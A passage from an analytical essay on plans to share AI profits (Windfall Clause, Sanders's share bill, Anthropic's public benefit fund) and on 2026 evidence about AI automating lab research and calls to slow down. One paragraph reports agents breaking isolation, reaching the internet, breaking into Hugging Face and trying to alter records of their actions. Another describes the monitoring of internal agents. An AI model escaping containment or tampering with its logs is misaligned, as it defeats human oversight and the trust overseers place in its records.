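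Some people would prefer governments to tax these profits, because elected politicians would then decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and cite survey evidence that most people hold governments responsible for helping workers succeed despite automation. They defend the clause mainly as more practical, because its supporters have to convince only individual companies, while a new tax needs a political majority. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on ways to spread AI's benefits and control, describes the clause as a middle way and notes a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits.

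### From payments to ownership

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the market value of companies above a certain size, paid in shares, and on the value of land, paid in cash. Every adult American citizen would receive an equal part of the shares and cash. Altman estimated that after a decade each adult would receive about $13,500 a year.

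A tax on market value applies even if a company reports no profit. The land tax would collect part of what landowners gain if machine labour becomes plentiful.

The economist Kaushik Basu has suggested a "universal basic share", which would give everyone a claim on part of the economy's profits instead of a fixed income. If profits doubled, the payments would double, whereas politicians would have to vote to raise an ordinary basic income.

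Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026 with a bill that would make AI companies give the US government half of their shares. He argues that AI was built on the collective work of creators, so the public should share in the wealth. *Democratising AI* makes a similar point about the centuries of human effort behind the training data. But much of that work came from other countries, so this argument also supports payments to people outside the United States.

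In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a critical essay, Cameron (2026) describes how the bill would work. Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. An independent commission would hold the shares and use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public received part of the AI business. The fund would also pay American families a yearly dividend of 5 percent, or $350 billion, roughly $1,000 per person.

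AI companies have published their own ideas. Cameron points to OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* and to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei suggests starting with better data on job losses and incentives for companies to employ people. For severe disruption, he adds a universal basic income, public wealth funds and shared ownership of companies.

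In July 2026, news reports said that OpenAI had suggested that it and other major AI companies each give the government a 5 percent stake. A later report claimed that Altman had rejected such a plan in private. President Trump, whose administration has already taken stakes in Intel and other companies, promised in June that the public would become "very rich" from AI. By October, he said only that he might seek a share.

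### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced in October that the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, if its stockholders approved. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose income because of AI. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund, the co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares, and a programme that matches employees' donations would together dedicate about 20 percent of the company's shares to public purposes.

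Portfolio.hu calculates that the initial 5 percent was worth $48.25 billion at Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion. When Anthropic went public in November, its share price of $83 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO is a win for venture*. At that valuation, the same 5 percent would be worth about $75 billion. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, by comparison, Anthropic had promised $200 million to study how society could prepare for AI's economic effects.

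The fund can't spend $75 billion until it sells the shares or earns income from them. A sale of all the shares at once would be nearly as large as Anthropic's public offering, which *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts at about $81 billion before the banks' option to buy extra shares. Even the full $75 billion would give each American a single payment of only about $220. Portfolio.hu also cites a McKinsey estimate that up to 11.8 million American workers may need to change occupation by 2030 because of automation and other economic changes. If the money went only to those workers, each would get about $6,400, which might pay for a training course but would not replace a year's wages.

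The rules for adding shares were still vague when Anthropic announced the fund. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that the company had not explained the baseline, how it would calculate each step, or whether the fund's stake would have a ceiling. The method of calculation could matter a great deal. In this example, the baseline is $1 trillion and the board always adds the extra 2 percent:

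| Anthropic's value | Fund's stake if each step is 50% above the previous step | Fund's stake if each step is 50% of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5% | 5% |
| $2 trillion | 7% | 9% |
| $5 trillion | 11% | 21% |
| $10 trillion | 15% | 41% |

At $10 trillion, the two readings differ by $2.6 trillion. Every increase is at the board's discretion, so it could also add nothing.

### Who controls Anthropic's fund

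The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says this structure lets it switch between kinds of giving more easily than a traditional charity would. The structure also leaves the company in control, which Portfolio.hu identifies as the plan's main risk. When it announced the fund, Anthropic had not said who would approve payments, who could qualify or when payments would begin. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that the company promised more detail on governance in the following months.

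Control of the board therefore matters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its share prospectus, states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. According to Zinner, they elect four of the seven directors and choose new trustees themselves. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of those votes. The trust makes it harder for investors to redirect the fund for profit, but the people the fund is meant to help have no vote.

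Anthropic's legal form constrains it only loosely. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts say this leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly.

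Elon Musk, who runs a rival of Anthropic, recommended giving the shares directly to the public. Anthropic would then have no say in who benefited. But many people would probably sell their shares, so ownership could become concentrated again within a few years.

### The proposals compared

Several of these plans use the word "share", but they would give the public very different rights.

| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives | Who controls the money or shares |
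|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | Yearly profits above 0.1% of world output | Potentially people anywhere, especially those whom AI harms | Not decided |
| Altman's 2021 plan | Large companies and landowners | A yearly tax | Adult American citizens | Each recipient |
| Basu's universal basic share | Owners of companies | Profits | Everyone | Depends on the law that creates it |
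| OpenAI's reported 5% idea | OpenAI and other major AI companies | An agreement with the government | The US government | The US government |
| Sanders's bill | Owners of large AI companies | A law requiring half of the shares | American families | An independent public commission |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's shareholders | Stockholder approval, then board decisions as the company's value rises | Charities or groups that the fund selects | Anthropic |

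Amodei's suggestions are not in the table because they are a range of policies for different degrees of disruption.

### Can a public fund provide both income and control?

Cameron argues that Sanders's fund can't both regulate AI companies and pay for public benefits. Technology companies pay small dividends because they reinvest their profits, and a 5 percent dividend would be about ten times their usual rate. Paying that much would leave them less to invest, and if the fund sold shares to raise the money instead, it would gradually lose its votes.

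A public fund that sold shares to pay a dividend would lose its influence over the company, but only gradually. A fund that began with half of a company and sold 5 percent of its holding each year would still own about a quarter of the company after 13 or 14 years. If the share price rose by 10 percent a year, the value of the remaining holding would still grow by about 4.5 percent a year. The public could therefore have both income and influence for a decade or more. If share prices fell, the fund would have to cut the dividend or sell its voting shares faster.

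Supporters often cite Norway, whose oil fund manages more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen. But Norway's fund invests oil money in thousands of companies around the world, partly to make the country less dependent on oil. An AI fund would instead tie public money to a few companies in one industry. Zuckerman says these companies may not become profitable. He also reports economists' warnings that the US would have to borrow to create a wealth fund because it runs a budget deficit. That objection applies to a fund that buys shares, but under Sanders's plan the companies would hand them over.

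### A state that owns the companies it regulates

Zuckerman worries that a public stake would protect AI companies from regulation and competition. If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 percent, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion. Families who expected a dividend might oppose the rule, and a government that relied on the money might delay it. The government could also be tempted to keep out foreign competitors or cheap open-weight models.

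Sanders wants the opposite effect, arguing that Americans must be able to slow AI down. Votes inside the company could reveal plans that an outside regulator would never see. Cameron replies that a government wanting to regulate AI can simply pass regulations. His argument is persuasive for rules that lawmakers can write in advance, but less so for decisions that companies make in secret and within days.

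Non-voting shares would weaken the government's direct influence but leave its financial interest in high share prices. Keeping the regulator's budget and staff separate from the fund would be a better protection, though voters would still care about their dividends.

### Investment and capital flight

Someone who invests $100 in a start-up with a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $1,500 can expect $150 on average. If the government takes half of every successful company, the average falls to $75, and the investment no longer makes sense. A levy on existing shares would do less harm if investors believed the government would not repeat it, as with the windfall taxes that Korinek and Stiglitz discuss. Cameron also doubts that the fund would be worth $7 trillion once the government had taken half of each company and said it wanted to be able to slow them down.

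Companies might move too. A company can change where it is registered more easily than it can move its data centres and staff, so a tax based on where it does business would be harder to avoid than one based on where it is registered. Founders who have not yet started a company can move most freely. Trammell and Patel's warning that capital moves faster when returns are high applies especially to yearly taxes, because investors can redirect each new round of spending.

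A voluntary promise has a similar weakness, because a company that gives money away may have less to spend on research than a rival that doesn't. O'Keefe and colleagues tried to limit this by asking for almost nothing until profits are enormous, but the public also receives almost nothing until then. Anthropic's fund strains the company's budget less because it uses shares rather than cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost, since they would own a smaller part of the company.

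### Slow and fast progress

If AI advances slowly, ordinary taxes and benefits may be enough, because governments can adjust them as they see who is losing work. The Windfall Clause might raise very little, because companies owe only small amounts until their profits pass 1 percent of world output. Altman's yearly tax suits slow progress fairly well, since ten years at 2.5 percent a year would give the public about 22 percent of each large company. Basu's payments would rise with profits, without much risk to public finances.

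Fast progress would leave much less time to build up a stake. If the main change took two years, Altman's tax would transfer only about 5 percent of each company in that time. Sanders's levy would transfer half at once, but only if Congress had already passed it. A 5 percent stake that the government already held would gain value automatically, while Anthropic's fund would receive a larger stake only if its board acted.

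The fund would also need cash quickly. If 10 million people lost their jobs in one year and each needed $30,000, the cost would be $300 billion. That is four times the value of Anthropic's initial commitment at its listing price, but slightly less than the yearly dividend Sanders promises. The Windfall Clause could raise more than that in a year, but a company spending all its revenue on new data centres would have no profits to share.

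In the most extreme case, one company would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a court might be unable to make it honour a promise or respect a shareholder vote. Collecting shares early therefore helps only if the government can still enforce ownership later. Brynjolfsson's concern about people who depend on the decisions of whoever controls the technology applies to all these plans.

### Sharing income and access between countries

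Sanders's and Altman's plans would pay Americans, but people in any country could lose work to AI. An Indian or Kenyan clerk who lost a job to an American model would receive nothing from either plan, and the clerk's own government would have difficulty taxing the model's American owner.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider the clause's ability to pay people across borders one of its main advantages over most current taxes. Money also goes further in poor countries. If the $488 billion from their example went to the poorest billion people, each would receive $488 a year, a large sum for someone who lives on a few dollars a day. Similarly, one aim of sharing profits listed in *Democratising AI* is to avoid widening the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag behind.

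A company that paid for schools or incomes around the world would gain a great deal of influence over governments that needed the money. An international body could distribute the funds instead, but governments would first have to agree on who runs it and how to divide the money. O'Keefe and colleagues left this question for later work. They wanted any distributor to be effective, accountable and acceptable to the public, but also acceptable enough to AI developers that they would sign.

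Countries can share access to AI as well as income. Anthropic already offers discounts to nonprofits and scientific institutions, and AI companies could offer similar ones to schools and clinics in poorer countries. But discounted access is a poor substitute for an income when someone has lost their job to AI.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that sharing profits internationally could reduce competition between countries for AI's benefits. A country that expected a reliable share of the income would lose less if a rival got ahead. But the income would not compensate it for the rival's military lead, so sharing profits could ease economic competition while doing little to stop countries from competing for power.

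## 2026: AI in the laboratories' own research, and the dispute over slowing down

Most plans for sharing the gains from AI would take years to become law or build up a fund. How much time remains depends partly on how much AI already speeds up its own development, and a few companies hold most of the evidence on that. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of it in 2026. By September the heads of both companies were calling for slower progress.

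### How much of the code Claude writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic's staff added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic's software could trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools rather than people. Its leaders have publicly cited 90 percent or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

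A line count does not show who made the decisions. If an engineer tells Claude which bug to fix, rejects its first attempt and approves the second, every line still counts as Claude's.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey in one of the company's risk reports, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

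Anthropic also tested Claude on pieces of research work:

| Test | Earlier result | Result in spring 2026 | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small AI model | about 3-fold (May 2025) | about 52-fold (April) | Timing and fixed correctness checks |
| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher who had gone off course | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April) | Claude |
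| Finishing open-ended coding tasks without corrections | about 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May) | Claude |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code four times faster. But the speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. For the second test, the company chose 129 moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that Claude has better judgement than the staff.

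In a larger experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

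### The R&D Automation Index

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

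Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to assess AI's work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders can't reproduce the ratings without the records.

The steep rise may also partly reflect where the scale sets its thresholds. If "most of a task" means 80 percent, and the share of each task that Claude did rose from 75 to 85 percent across a large group of similar tasks, the whole group would move from AL3 to AL4 even though Claude had improved only a little. Critics of "emergent" abilities had raised the same objection to tests with a pass mark.

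### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Chan and colleagues summarise the claim as systems "routinely" completing such tasks. The Indian Express notes that the company's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

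A system can complete many tasks of this length and still be unreliable. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which take experienced researchers hours or days. They also describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference, so this shows that AI can produce an acceptable paper, but not that it can produce an important one.

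### Why research speeds up less than automation

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark took the company's data as a sign that AI progress would speed up in the coming years, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). But the computer scientist Mark Riedl, quoted in Scientific American, thought the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train".

The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of the speed-up that the index implies. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster. If the work at AL3 also took half as long, the speed-up would be about 2.4 times. This calculation assumes that all the work would have been worth a person's time. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that removed nearly all errors of one type, a job that an engineer estimated would have taken a person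 four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

The eightfold rise in code has a similar problem. The table assumes that research depends equally on code and on other work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, so it uses the same equal-weight formula as before. It also assumes that the other work stays constant while code rises eightfold.

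| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Research output rises |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.3-fold |
| 0 | not at all |

The third row uses the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software development, which may or may not hold for AI research.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled what the eightfold figure implies for research speed, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. One reply to his post gives the example of a researcher who used to spend half the working day on coding and needs a fixed amount of code for each result. Faster coding could at most double that researcher's output of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that coding used to take up at least seven-eighths of the day, or that people now write code they would not have bothered with before. Another reply describes a team that tests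 more product ideas, each at lower cost, but finds good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic has run into such limits itself. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now have far more project ideas than they can pursue.

Experiments also need computing power, so progress speeds up less than researchers do. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times. If Anthropic is right, the fourfold gain its staff reported was far too small to double progress. On Redwood Research's estimate, that gain would have nearly doubled progress,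 which is one reason to suspect that the staff overestimated it.

### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the report's indicators that progress had become 1.97 times faster.

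The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but in the public statement the company gave a firm answer to a question it privately considered open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

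METR's own estimate of the acceleration in October was about 1.9 times. It attributed most of this to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. By Redwood Research's conversion, a real 12-fold gain in productivity should have much more than doubled the pace of progress. Either the staff were too optimistic again, or experiments limit research more than Redwood Research assumes.

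METR saw no sign of bottlenecks large enough to stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement about the most important part of the evidence.

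Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation is much weaker than METR's finding. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model, and nobody knows how quickly that will change.

Research could also double in speed without starting a loop that sustains itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in July 2026 by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, examines when AI could keep accelerating progress even if a company stopped adding staff and computing power. Chan and colleagues cite the paper for their judgement that productivity gains had not reached that point, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. Anthropic's progress does not settle whether AI has reached it, because METR ruled out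 only faster growth in training compute as the cause, and steady growth may still have been necessary. If the returns to research effort are low, progress could slow down again once that growth stopped. However, Cunningham and his colleagues published their paper before Anthropic had finished training two of the internal models that METR studied.

### The argument for starting early

Some people once saw rapid work on AI as a way to slow the final stage. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI argued that the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. If developers built AGI early, they would have less spare computing power to scale it up suddenly, so people would have time to learn from each system before the next one arrived.

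At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use for hardware prices and spending, total computing power rises about 3.75-fold a year. If developers stopped training larger models for two years but kept buying chips, they would have about 14 times as much computing power when they resumed. Progress could then be much more abrupt than if they had never stopped.

This is a good argument against a pause that lets chip purchases continue. It is a weaker argument for hurrying, because early successes attract investment, and some of today's chips might not exist if AI had received less attention. The argument also concerns hardware, but a loop driven by better software could speed up without new chips.

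Someone who accepted the argument in 2023 could still favour slowing down in 2026, because the aim was to make the last stage gradual. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that leading developers might eventually need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for training.

### The calls of 2026 and the replies

In June, Anthropic said that slowing AI down would probably be good if it gave society more time to deal with the consequences. It said a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its main competitors verifiably did so too, but it thought that stopping alone would mostly change which company led.

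These questions became more urgent over the summer. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They communicated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. OpenAI then paused some of its training. In September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

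Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He also called for government regulation, and Anthropic invited outside evaluators to work inside the company with access similar to its own staff's.

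The replies differed mainly over who should set the pace. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Altman supported a slower pace, but he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe. An evaluator who finds a model dangerous can't make a company wait unless the company has agreed to do so or the law requires it.

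METR was examining Anthropic's data when Amodei's essay appeared, and in November it reported that the company was still moving at about twice its earlier pace. The essay could still have been sincere, because Anthropic had already said that it saw little point in stopping alone. But the continued pace shows that calling for a slowdown has little effect while every company waits for the others.

### What Chan and colleagues propose

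Chan and colleagues offer the most detailed policies for this situation. Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so some of the people who would have to follow the policies support them. The policies have three aims.

**Seeing what happens inside the companies.** Governments would require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their algorithms improve, any incidents involving their internal models, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. This information would make it much easier to estimate the returns to research effort, which are uncertain on today's data. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power stations.

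To be able to slow AI down, governments could make further development depend on safety measures, or limit how fast AI's capabilities may rise. They could also arrange with data centres to halt particular experiments, and require risky work to take place on isolated networks. Countries would develop ways to verify each other's compliance before they needed them, and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games.

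Governments would prepare by writing emergency plans, using AI to speed up their own work and strengthening defences against biological attacks. Citizens and the branches of government would get AI tools good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

Reporting seems the easiest of these to justify now, because it would be useful whether or not an explosion follows. A speed limit would be much harder to write because it needs a measure of capability that companies can't manipulate. METR's longest tasks are already too easy for the best models, and a change of harness can raise a score several-fold, so regulators would need better tests before they could fairly punish anyone for going too fast. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing such tools in advance, since progress during an explosion would be faster than normal lawmaking.

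### What extra time could achieve

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse. If a century of progress took five years, society would have six months to settle a question it would otherwise have had ten years to debate. Their examples include new weapons, the rights of digital beings, and the ownership of resources in space.

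One response is to build superintelligent AI first and ask it for advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will not always work, because some of the problems will arrive, and some opportunities to act will pass, before the AI can help. They mainly recommend preparing now, which people could do with or without a slowdown.

A slowdown could also let safety work catch up. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect, and a separate system picked out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People looked at about 50 of the most serious cases. More time would let researchers measure how often the automatic systems miss something, before more capable agents take over more of the work.

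How much a slowdown helps depends on what companies do with it. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research computing power for safety in one week of July. If that week was typical, moving all of the computing power to safety for about three weeks would give safety research as much computing power as it normally gets in a year. Some safety research depends more on expert staff than on computers, so the work would not speed up as much. A company that just stopped training and waited would gain much less.

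Workers and governments would also benefit from a slowdown, because retraining, legislation and elections take time no matter how capable AI becomes. But an extra year would help little if they didn't know the change was coming and so didn't prepare. Fear of sudden job losses may be what persuades politicians to act.

### What delay could cost

A slowdown would also postpone benefits. If AI would otherwise help cure a disease that kills 500,000 people a year, a one-year delay could lead to up to 500,000 more deaths. The loss would be smaller if today's models already suggested more promising drugs than hospitals could test, because clinical trials would then limit how quickly cures arrived. A limit on training new models would also leave companies free to use existing ones. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities stay at their present level.

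Whether a delay is worth the lost cures and growth depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the delay reduces that risk. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible will see only the losses. Chan and colleagues consider the risk serious enough to prepare for, but they also say governments should weigh it against the losses from delayed progress.

If some developers slow down, rivals may continue and take the lead. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could end up less safe. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose chips. Countries have verified similar promises under arms control treaties, but those arrangements took decades to build. The objection about rivals applies mainly to a slowdown that some leading developers ignore, and it is also a reason to work on verification early.

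The power to slow AI down is dangerous too. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government restrain every company except one it favours. Established companies might also welcome expensive safety requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. Sceptics quoted by Scientific American see Anthropic's warnings partly as a business strategy. But a company can stand to profit from a good rule, so the rule's design matters more than its supporters' motives.

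### Who has to slow down

A slowdown can either narrow or widen the gap between developers. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader and both make one month of progress, at today's pace, each month. For the next year, a rule halves the speed of whoever it covers:

| Who has to slow down | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 |
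| Only the leader | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| The leader now, and the rival once it reaches the leader's starting level | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Only the rival | 12 | 6 | 12 |

Rules that cover only the leader spread power most quickly, but they also remove the leader's reason to cooperate. If the rival is in a country that has not signed the agreement, it will overtake the leader soon after the year ends. Rules that exempt only one company, or only a government's own project, concentrate power. Chan and colleagues suggest applying the strictest reporting and auditing rules either to companies at the frontier or to any company above a fixed level of ability. A speed limit that applied above a fixed level would work like the fourth row, narrowing the gap without letting the rival overtake the leader.

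When the leader and its rival both slow to half their previous speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but the rival needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's present level. Users of open-weight models could therefore have to wait longer for the abilities the leading company already has. The main benefit is that the leader can't turn a lead of a few months into one of several years by speeding up first.

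A slowdown could also shift income. Slower automation would protect wages for longer, but owners of the best existing models might earn more because they would spend less on training and face fewer new competitors. Spreading income more widely would still require taxes, public shareholdings or cheaper access to the models. Profit-based plans such as the Windfall Clause might raise more money during a slowdown, since companies would have less reason to reinvest all their profits.
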